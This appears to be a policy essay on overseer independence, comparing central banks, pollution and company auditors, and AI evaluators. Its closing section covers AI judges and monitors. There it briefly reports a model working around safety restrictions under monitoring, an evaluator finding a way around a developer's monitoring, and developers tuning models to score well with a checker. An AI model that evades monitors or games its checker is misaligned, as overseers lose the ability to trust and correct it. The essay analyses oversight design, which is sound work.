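The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) have more say over their goals. American law sets stable prices and maximum employment as the Fed's goals, and the European treaties make price stability the ECB's main goal. But each bank itself defined stable prices as 2% inflation.

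A government can also keep a power to overrule the central bank, provided that the government loses something by using it. Debelle and Fischer cite a model by Lohmann (1992) in which this arrangement makes the bank respond proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones. Britain's Treasury has such a power for extreme economic circumstances, but would need to seek Parliament's approval to use it, and has never used it. It is easier to hold a government accountable for an open override than for pressing the governor in a private telephone call.

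A legislature could similarly decide how much risk from AI is acceptable and let evaluators choose the tests. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, each company writes the standard its own auditor will check it against. But the central bank model also depends on a visible result. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, and anyone can compare it with the 2% target. No similar figure shows how many dangerous models an evaluator has missed, so a clear goal would do less to make an AI overseer accountable than it does for a central bank.

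### Does independence lower inflation?

Economists usually measure a central bank's independence by scoring the laws that govern it. They check who appoints the governor, how long the term lasts, and whether the government can overrule the bank or make it lend to the government. The choice of questions matters because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* points out, independence can be defined in several ways.

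Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland scored highest for independence and had average inflation of about 3% a year. New Zealand and Spain scored lowest and averaged about 8%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so lower inflation didn't seem to require sacrificing either growth or jobs. The finding helped to make independence popular. Debelle (2017), in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, recalls that independence was "all the rage" when he and Fischer wrote their paper.

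Sixteen countries are a small sample, and the law may not describe what happens in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the laws of 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors was a better indicator of inflation. Argentina replaced its governor nearly once a year for decades, regardless of the term set in law. Similarly, the number of evaluators an AI developer has dropped might reveal more about their independence than the wording of its contracts.

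Studies with more data have conflicting results. Garriga and Rodriguez (2020) examined 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation, especially in democracies. But Klomp and de Haan (2010) allowed the effect to differ between more than 100 countries and found no general relationship.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) offer a possible reason for the disagreement. They found that after countries reformed their central banks, inflation fell most where the constitution placed moderate limits on political leaders. Leaders who faced very weak limits could ignore the new law. In countries with strong limits, policy was already fairly good, so the reform had less to improve.

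The direction of causation is also unclear. Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a strong lobby against inflation, particularly in the financial sector, tend both to choose independent central banks and to support the painful policies that keep inflation low. Many Germans still feared inflation long after the hyperinflation of 1923, so a country that copied Germany's central bank law might not get Germany's results. Comparing the same country before and after a reform helps, because public attitudes usually change slowly. But a government may reform its central bank just as it decides to fight inflation, so the comparison doesn't fully solve the problem.

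Independence therefore probably helps, but how much depends on whether politicians respect it. An AI evaluator's legal protection is likely to have the same weakness.

### Three rules for publishing votes

Central bank committees differ in what they let the public see:

| | Each member's vote | The discussion | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Public with the decision | Minutes at once, transcripts of decision meetings after eight years | Each member should answer personally for their vote |
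| ECB | Confidential | A summary without names after four weeks, full minutes after 30 years | Members should act for the whole euro area, not their own country |
| Federal Reserve | Public with the decision | Minutes mostly without names after three weeks, transcripts after about five years | The public should have a record, but members need to speak freely |

The Bank of England publishes how each member of its rate-setting committee votes, so members have to answer to Parliament for their own votes. Publishing the votes hasn't made them unanimous. In August 2005 the committee cut rates by five votes to four, with the governor, Mervyn King, in the minority. In 2014 the Bank asked Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, to review its transparency. He recommended publishing transcripts of the meetings at which members decide, but keeping an earlier, exploratory discussion private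 so that members could try out ideas.

The ECB's council consists of a six-member board and the governors of the euro countries' national central banks. A governor who voted for higher rates during a recession at home could expect criticism from politicians and newspapers there. Buiter (1999), in *Alice in Euroland*, objected that nobody can hold the governors to account without knowing how they voted. Otmar Issing, then the ECB's chief economist, replied that publishing votes would invite national pressure on the governors.

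Unattributed votes also make bribery harder, for the same reason a secret ballot does. A government can promise a governor a good job in return for a vote, but it can't check how the governor voted. In the earlier model, the governor's exposure stays high because everyone knows who sits on the council, but the bribe B has much less effect because nobody can make it depend on the vote.

This protection is weaker in practice, because members can reveal their own votes. When the ECB announced a bond-buying programme in September 2012, its president, Mario Draghi, said that one member had dissented but did not name the dissenter. The Bundesbank made its president's opposition public the same day. A governor who has sold a vote could disclose that vote in the same way.

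Unattributed votes protect members only if the group is large enough. METR came close to the ECB's rule when it presented its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up as the view of most of its team. But a developer that has met everyone on a small team can probably guess who disagreed.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Reserve's rule on transcripts began by accident. Its rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), had long taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and members generally believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that the staff had kept typed transcripts going back to 1976.

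Greenspan had warned Congress that quick publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Federal Open Market Committee decided to publish the old transcripts and release new ones after five years. Members who had spoken as if no outsider would ever read their words knew, once the transcripts were discovered, that historians, journalists and future employers would read them.

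Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used this change as a natural experiment in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They expected members who knew that others would read their words to work harder to have something worth saying, an effect they call discipline. They also expected conformity, in which members avoid remarks that might make them look foolish, as Prat's theory of experts who want to appear competent predicts.

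To measure these effects, the researchers counted how often members spoke, asked questions or cited figures. To analyse what members said, they used an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "wage", "employment" and "labour". Each group is a topic, and the algorithm estimates how much of a statement belongs to each one. They used these estimates to measure how many topics a member covered and how closely the member's choice of topics matched Greenspan's.

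Hansen and colleagues compared how newer and experienced members' speech changed after 1993. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because the economy also changed, and in 1994 the committee began announcing its rate changes immediately. People early in their careers have more reason to worry about their reputations, so publication should affect them more. For instance, if experienced members cited 10% more figures after 1993 and newer members cited 25% more, the researchers would attribute the extra 15 percentage points to publication. Anything that changed everyone's speech equally would cancel out.

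They found evidence of both effects. Publication apparently improved newer members' preparation but made them worse at debate. In discussions of the state of the economy, they brought more data than before, relative to veterans. In discussions of what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth and contributed in a more scripted way.

Hansen and colleagues judged which effect mattered more by measuring each member's influence, meaning how far other members, including Greenspan, later took up the topics that member had raised. Newer members' influence grew after 1993, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

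That last step is the least certain. Colleagues may take up a point because it is safe and familiar, and the study doesn't measure whether the committee chose better interest rates. It also covers only one committee, under an unusually dominant chairman. Comparing newcomers with veterans cancels out any change the two groups shared, so the study would miss part of the damage if veterans also became more cautious.

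Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, looked more directly at disagreement by recording whether each member objected aloud to Greenspan's proposals in the transcripts from 1989 to 1997. Members became less willing to object once they knew the transcripts would become public. This fits the conformity effect, though Greenspan's growing reputation may also have discouraged objections.

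Published votes show much less disagreement than the transcripts do. In an earlier study of the same years, Meade (2005) estimated that committee members disagreed with the chairman's proposal in discussion about 30% of the time but voted against it only 7.5% of the time.

The pattern of dissent changed sharply at about the time of the discovery. The FOMC has 12 votes when every seat is full. Seven belong to governors, whom the US president nominates, and five to the presidents of regional reserve banks, whom the US president doesn't choose. According to Calomiris (2020), governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993. Governors' share of all dissents fell from 55% before 1994 to 5% afterwards. Regional presidents still dissented 72 times between 1994 and 2013.

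Calomiris believes that members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. Publishing transcripts can't have caused the whole change, because the transcripts covered governors and regional presidents alike. Governors work in the same building in Washington and can negotiate with the chair more easily. But if publication pushed some of the real argument into private conversations, the public got a fuller record of meetings that had become less important. An AI evaluator that had to publish its internal debates might also start holding them in private.

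Delay didn't prevent these effects, since members changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. A five-year delay would also be too long to hold AI evaluators to account, because developers replace their models much faster than that. For evaluators, the delay would need to outlast the decision about a model's release and perhaps the next contract, but it wouldn't need to be much longer than that.

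### What political pressure does

Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched analysts' reports on 118 central banks for signs of pressure from politicians between 2010 and 2018. About a tenth of the banks faced reported pressure at any given time, nearly always to make borrowing cheaper. Reported pressure was associated with higher inflation. This doesn't prove that the banks gave in, because people may expect higher inflation as soon as they hear about the pressure. The method also misses pressure that stayed private.

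*Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024) uses presidential records to count personal interactions between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Many such meetings are harmless, so Drechsel used a known case to identify pressure. Before the 1972 election, President Richard Nixon pushed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low, as Nixon's tapes and Burns's diary confirm.

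Drechsel estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's would raise American prices by around 7% over the following decade, with no clear effect on growth. The figure depends heavily on how well the Nixon episode represents other cases, and the 1970s had other causes of inflation, including oil shocks. Still, officials' appointment diaries are useful evidence. A public log of contacts between AI evaluators and developers' executives would let outsiders look for signs of similar pressure.

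Published votes can also help someone who wants to reward loyalty, because members who hope for promotion know that the person making the appointment can check how they voted. In July 2025 two Fed governors appointed by President Trump, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted for a rate cut that the majority rejected. Trump wanted lower rates, and Waller was a candidate to be the next chair. Their votes may well have been sincere, since weak employment figures appeared two days later. But in December Trump wrote, in a post that the District Court quotes, "Anybody that disagrees with me will never be the Fed Chairman!"

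### The case against Powell

Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve until May 2026, was the main target of Trump's campaign for lower interest rates. The District Court refers to at least 100 statements in which the president or his deputies attacked Powell and pressed for cuts. Prosecutors in Washington then opened a criminal investigation into an expensive renovation of the Fed's buildings and into Powell's testimony to Congress about it. They served two subpoenas on the Fed's board.

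Powell made the investigation public in January 2026. The board asked the court to cancel the subpoenas, and Chief Judge James Boasberg did so in March. He found "abundant evidence" that their main purpose was to make Powell give in or resign, and no evidence that Powell had committed a crime. Federal law doesn't let the president dictate interest rates, and Boasberg reasoned that prosecutors couldn't do so indirectly.

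On 3 April, Boasberg refused the government's request to reconsider his ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Justice Department closed the investigation that month. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ's Pirro Asks Judge to Toss Earlier Ruling on Fed Subpoenas* (2026) reports that prosecutors then asked Boasberg to throw out the ruling as no longer necessary. He refused, according to Raw Story's *Judge piles on Jeanine Pirro with second beat down* (2026).

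The Fed's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the renovation's costs had more than doubled from the first estimates and criticised how the project was managed, but found no evidence of a crime by Powell. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 2 October that the Justice Department would not reopen the criminal case (Brown, 2026, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*). Trump still wants Powell to resign, but Powell has stayed on as a governor, a post he can hold until January 2028, and said the administration's legal actions had left him "no choice but to stay".

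Powell had advantages that an AI evaluator would lack. The Fed's own lawyers fought the subpoenas, while the small non-profits that OpenAI subpoenaed had to find and pay for theirs. Trump's public posts also made the motive easy to prove. A developer could send the same kind of legal demand without ever mentioning the evaluator in public, and a judge would then have no public statements to cite as evidence of motive.

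### The attempt to remove Cook

Trump has also tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors. Federal law gives governors 14-year terms and lets the president remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump told Cook she was dismissed, citing allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. Cook denies the allegations and argues that Trump's real aim is to force interest rates down.

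Two lower courts let Cook stay on as a Federal Reserve governor while she challenged her dismissal, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court did the same by five votes to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the court decided that governors' protection from removal without cause is constitutional, that judges can review a president's claim to have cause, and that a governor is entitled to notice and a chance to reply before removal. The court said that cause must meet a "substantial threshold" but didn't define it, and it didn't decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or serious enough.

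The administration is now trying to meet the court's conditions. In October Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that both sides asked the judge in November to pause Cook's lawsuit.

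The committee will recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). It has set a hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing'* (2026). Cook has refused to attend, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision that Trump had already made. The White House has warned that the committee may hold her absence against her. She was still a governor as of early December.

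Hiding individual votes would have done little to protect Powell or Cook. Trump blamed Powell for the committee's decisions because Powell was its chair, and removing Cook would open a seat for someone else however she had voted. The accusations against them concerned building costs in Powell's case and old mortgage papers in Cook's, rather than interest rates. A rule that allows removal only for cause gives an opponent a reason to search for a cause. A developer that had promised not to drop an evaluator without good reason might likewise look for a breach of confidentiality.

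So it matters a great deal who decides whether the cause for removal is good enough. Cook has kept her post because judges Trump can't dismiss reviewed his decision while she stayed in office. If she had needed to leave first and sue for lost pay, Trump could have filled her seat long before she won.

On the day it ruled for Cook, the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) describes the Fed as the one important exception.

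The court justified that exception partly by pointing to the first national banks, which Congress made independent of the president in the country's early years. AI oversight has no comparable history, so if Congress created a federal AI regulator whose leaders had fixed terms, a president who disliked one of their findings could probably still dismiss them.

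## Does it matter who chooses, pays and names an auditor?

Who chooses and pays an auditor matters a great deal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues stopped factories in the Indian state of Gujarat from picking and paying their own pollution auditors, and had other people recheck some of the auditors' work (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Naming the individual in charge of an audit has had less consistent results. Company audits seem to have improved after Britain required it, but researchers found no clear change in the United States.

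### When the client hires the auditor

Unlike judges and central bankers, company auditors depend on the people they oversee for their income. Investors rely on an outside auditor to check a company's accounts, but the company pays the auditor and can replace one who objects too often.

The energy company Enron hid debts and inflated its profits until it went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen signed its audit reports only in the firm's name, so investors, unlike Enron, didn't know who had approved the accounts. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

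Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then the firm had lost its clients. The risk of a heavy penalty for a firm evidently doesn't guarantee honest work from a team whose income depends on one client.

Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, and by restricting the consulting auditors can sell to companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't do this. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues describe banks that took a security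 to another agency if the first refused to give it a top rating.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court has required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. The rules for auditors looked strict. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification.

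But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper testing at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently made up readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

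| Change | How it worked | Why it might make auditors more honest |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use it | A plant can't reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it |
| Central pool | A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | Pay covers the testing and doesn't depend on the findings |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks | Someone is more likely to discover a false reading |
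| Accuracy pay, second year only | The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Careful work pays better |

At plants under the old rules, 59% of back-check readings for soot and other airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' own readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points but didn't end false reporting, since a suspicious number of particle readings still fell just below the limit.

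Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and didn't merely attract more honest ones. Likewise, an AI evaluator's good record under one contract may be weak evidence of how it will behave under a contract with worse incentives.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from accurate reports, because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of all plants in the study had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. More honest reports on AI models might change much less if nobody with similar powers acted on them.

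### Which part did the work?

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the plants received all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business even with back-checks. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the tests would still have a reason to skip them.

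Paying auditors for accuracy seemed to improve reports further when it began in the second year, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't randomise the change. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results, because the new fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, while the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more than skipping it.

The auditors visited the plants three times a year, and nobody hid their identities. In the earlier model, the reform therefore left exposure (p) at 1 and changed the other terms. The fully named overseer faced expected blame of 30 and a temptation of 65, which combined a bribe or threat worth 60 with the 5 saved by skipping the work. Suppose that 45 of the 60 came from the hope of being rehired. Random assignment would remove that part and cut the temptation to 20, below the expected blame, so the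 overseer would work honestly. If back-checks also raised the chance of discovery from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected blame would rise to 50, and a plant would have to offer more than 45 in cash to buy a false report.

In the experiment's second year, the researchers used each auditor's accuracy score to set its pay, without having to publish a ranking of auditors. An overseer can therefore face consequences for careless work even if the public never sees its individual record.

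Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and by the same methods. A second AI evaluator could similarly rerun a test if the developer gave it the same model and settings. But two careful evaluators can disagree about whether the results indicate a serious risk, so paying them for agreement might reward guessing each other's opinions.

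### When audit partners have to be named

Since 2009, the partner who leads a British company's audit and approves its conclusions has had to sign the report in their own name as well as the firm's. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found several signs that audits improved afterwards. Unexplained accounting adjustments to profits shrank, fewer companies reached the profit thresholds that tempt managers to adjust the accounts, and auditors expressed formal reservations more often. Audit fees also rose, perhaps because partners did more work or wanted compensation for the added personal risk.

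Results from other countries are less encouraging. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no clear improvement when the Netherlands introduced a similar signature rule. American audit firms have had to name the partner in a public filing since 2017. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) used several comparison groups and found no consistent evidence that this requirement immediately changed audit quality or fees. In *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?*, Doxey, Lawson and colleagues (2021) found no sign that investors traded on the filings.

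British rules require the partner to sign the audit report, which may make them feel more personally responsible. In the United States, the firm can name the partner on a separate form, filed up to 35 days after the report becomes public, and the partner doesn't have to sign anything personally. But this difference in rules can't be the whole explanation, because Dutch partners had to sign too.

Timing may matter more, because Britain's rule took effect during the financial crisis, when many auditors were becoming more cautious anyway. Carcello and Li tried to allow for wider trends, but it is hard to separate the effects of a nationwide rule from those of a crisis that happens at the same time. American partners already faced PCAOB inspections, lawsuits and discipline by their own firms, so publishing their names may have added little to the blame they expected. Researchers also have to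 infer audit quality from accounting figures that change for many reasons, so they could miss a small improvement or mistake something else for one.

These rules test only part of the trade-off, because the client and the audit firm already knew who the partner was. Naming the partner publicly raised attribution slightly and didn't change the partner's exposure to the client. The British results therefore suggest that public naming can help when the interested party already knows the name, as a developer does with embedded AI evaluators. They don't show what would happen if a developer learned the name of an evaluator it couldn't previously identify.

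Public naming can be useful even if it doesn't improve the average audit. In Sweden, where partners' names were already public, Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni (2015) found that a partner who was too lenient with one client tended to be lenient with others, and that the pattern persisted over time. An audit firm's average record would have hidden these differences between partners. A partner's record takes years to build, so studies of a rule's first year could miss this benefit.

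British law also provides for auditors who face danger from outsiders. Animal-rights activists had targeted firms that worked for Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company, and its auditor Deloitte resigned in 2003. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company can leave its auditor's name out of the published report if naming it would create a serious risk of violence or intimidation, but the company must give the name to the government, so the auditor can still be traced. The exemption protects an auditor from activists, but not from pressure by the company, which knows the auditor's name and decides whether to withhold it.

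### AEF-1 and its gaps

AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules on independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its own *Governance* page, so the standard comes from organisations it would cover.

AEF-1 bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. According to Kalkar and colleagues, people who directly hold shares in the company, or whose immediate family members do, should take no part in evaluating it. The standard's checklist also covers whether any evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor.

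In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the word "currently" in the AEF-1 checklist excludes people who have just left the developer, recently finished consulting for it or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points to a former OpenAI employee who contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and whose recent job there doesn't appear in the report's checklist.

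AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop one developer from controlling another's evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from the work because of it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A developer with a stake in a rival's evaluator would have more reason to want a harsh report on the rival than a kind one, so readers would need to know about the stake before deciding how much weight to give the evaluator's warnings.

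The gaps are in the wording of the standard, so anyone can check them without relying on Bak-Coleman, a hostile critic who dismisses warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "crank claims". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also argues that the Forum's members share funders and staff with the AI industry. The gaps matter most for organisations less candid than METR, which disclosed a team member's job talks with Anthropic although the checklist didn't ask about them.

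The AI Evaluator Forum's later *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar evaluators who work inside developers from doing other significant business with frontier developers or taking any payment that depends on their findings. This needn't rule out accuracy pay like Gujarat's, which depended on whether a second measurement agreed with the auditor's, not on whether the plant passed. The letter also calls for developers to admit several evaluators and let them report where they disagree, which would give readers some of the benefit of a back-check. But the developer would still choose all the evaluators, and as Bak-Coleman points out, AEF-1 can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of future access.

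### What an assurance level measures

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

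At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, and the paper calls for research to make them so.

A higher assurance level helps an auditor find problems, but it doesn't remove an incentive to stay quiet about them. Suppose deeper access lets an auditor find 90% of dangers instead of 60%. If the auditor wants repeat business and reports only half of what it finds, readers hear about 45%. An honest auditor with the weaker access would report 60%. An assurance level is therefore informative only if readers also know who chose and paid the auditor.

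The paper acknowledges this problem and recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and a waiting period before people move between developers and audit firms. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

AVERI, the non-profit whose founder Miles Brundage led the paper, has its own conflicts of interest to manage. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI certification, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says the employees' donations are a sign that insiders want more accountability. He may be right, but METR's policy doesn't allow such donations.

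### Accreditation, and who asks for it

Audit firms are calling for an outside body to accredit auditors as competent and impartial. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors and independent reviews of their work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect firms that do the work properly from being undercut by firms that don't.

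Both have a commercial interest in requiring accreditation. Established firms can afford to get accredited, and the requirement would keep out cheaper competitors, including some small groups of specialists who know frontier models well. But the fear of undercutting has some basis, since audits in Gujarat sold for less than they cost to carry out.

The evidence from Gujarat also suggests that accreditation alone won't do much. Auditors there already needed certificates, technical degrees and regular recertification, and they still falsified 29% of readings when the plants hired them. Accreditation can exclude people who don't know how to test a model, but it does much less about competent auditors who have a reason not to test it properly.

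### A fund between the payer and the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for evaluations but not choose who does them. The law would require developers to pay fees in advance into a common fund. A fund administrator, governed separately from the body that licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), would select an IVO for each job and pay it.

IVOs would bid by submitting evaluation plans. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject bidders that lacked the necessary skills or security, then compare the costs of the remaining bids. If several IVOs qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work and wouldn't pay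 more for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The licensing body would also review a mix of random evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. The results could affect which IVOs got future work. This is similar to Gujarat's back-checks, but examining an evaluator's files is a weaker check than repeating the test.

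Competitive bidding departs further from the Gujarat design. An evaluator that bids for work has to please the committee instead of the developer. Developers could regain much of their influence by persuading the government to appoint sympathetic committee members. A lottery among the qualified bidders would give the committee less power, though it might assign a difficult job to an evaluator that barely qualified.

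Other proposals would rely more on the companies' cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests a federal body, funded by voluntary company fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would start a pooled fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group. Both could begin sooner than a scheme that needs a new law to raise money, but the developers with the most to hide could refuse to join or leave after a bad report.

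Kalkar and colleagues cite the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a precedent for compulsory fees. It is a good precedent for collecting the money but not for assigning auditors, because the fees support the board, which inspects auditors, while companies still hire the auditors themselves. By assigning auditors, the fund would go further than American financial auditing has since Enron.

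### Are there enough evaluators?

Random assignment needs a pool of people who can do the work. In Gujarat, more certified auditors volunteered than the experiment needed, probably because it paid well, and they took standard measurements that any trained team could take.

Frontier AI has far fewer auditors. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites surveys showing that auditors lack shared standards and tools and work mostly in well-resourced places. Each audit also takes longer. Apollo Research is committing six people to OpenAI for four months, whereas a Gujarat auditor spent about three days a year at each plant.

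A small pool of auditors weakens random assignment even if the draw is fair. Suppose a developer needs two audits a year and only four auditors can do them. If each audit goes to one of the four at random, a given auditor has a 44% chance of auditing that developer at least once in any year. With 40 qualified auditors, the chance would be about 5%. An auditor that expects to return soon has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer's staff, even if the developer can't choose its auditor.

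Strict conflict rules would shrink the pool further. A four-year ban on evaluating a former employer would exclude some of the people who best understand how that developer works. A newly assigned team would also need time to learn the developer's systems, and METR's discovery of a way around Anthropic's monitoring suggests that such knowledge can matter.

For now, drawing lots is probably more realistic for narrow jobs, such as rerunning a published test or trying to bypass a model's safeguards, because many more people can do these than can run a full embedded evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues also propose letting several specialist organisations share an evaluation, with one accountable for the result, and spending part of the fund on training and new entrants. A guaranteed fee might attract more people, as it did in Gujarat. But the Gujarat auditors were already certified when the experiment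 began, and AI evaluators have no comparable certification yet.

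## Do AI systems used as overseers face the same trade-off?

AI overseers partly face the same trade-off. An AI system has no career, savings or family, so nobody can bribe or threaten it as they could a person. But a developer that wants a better report can put pressure on whoever controls the system, since they can retrain, replace or reconfigure it. Publishing which model does the checking lets outsiders test that model, but it also lets a developer tune its own model to score well with the checker.

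### The jobs AI overseers do

AI overseers most commonly grade other models' answers. Researchers call a model that does this an LLM judge, after the large language models behind chatbots. Developers use these judges because people can't read everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes tens of thousands of targeted test transcripts. Experts read hundreds of transcripts, and AI systems helped with the rest of the review.

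AI systems also monitor agents at work. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. By January 2027, the company wants AI systems to analyse records of all its critical AI development work for concerning behaviour by employees as well as models, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

In an automated audit, one model acts as an investigator who tests the target model in many situations, and a second model scores the results. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. AI systems now also work as red-teamers. Anthropic compared one with people who had competed for rewards by trying to get past the company's filters against biological weapons. The automated system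 matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days to do work that had taken people weeks or months.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section of its safety report for Mythos 5.1, along with access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft left out anything important. In its published review, the model called the draft accurate and wrote, "My reservations concern selection rather than accuracy." It noted that the draft described one incident in detail but covered two related observations only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed outside partners' approval to say more about the two observations.

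### What counts as an AI overseer's identity

A person can usually be identified by name, but a model's name isn't enough to identify an AI overseer, because its verdict also depends on the model's version, its instructions and settings, and who runs it.

*RAudit* (2026) used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, to judge the same answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to tell good criticism from bad when GPT-4o was the judge, but appeared to give in to criticism too easily when GPT-5.2 was the judge.

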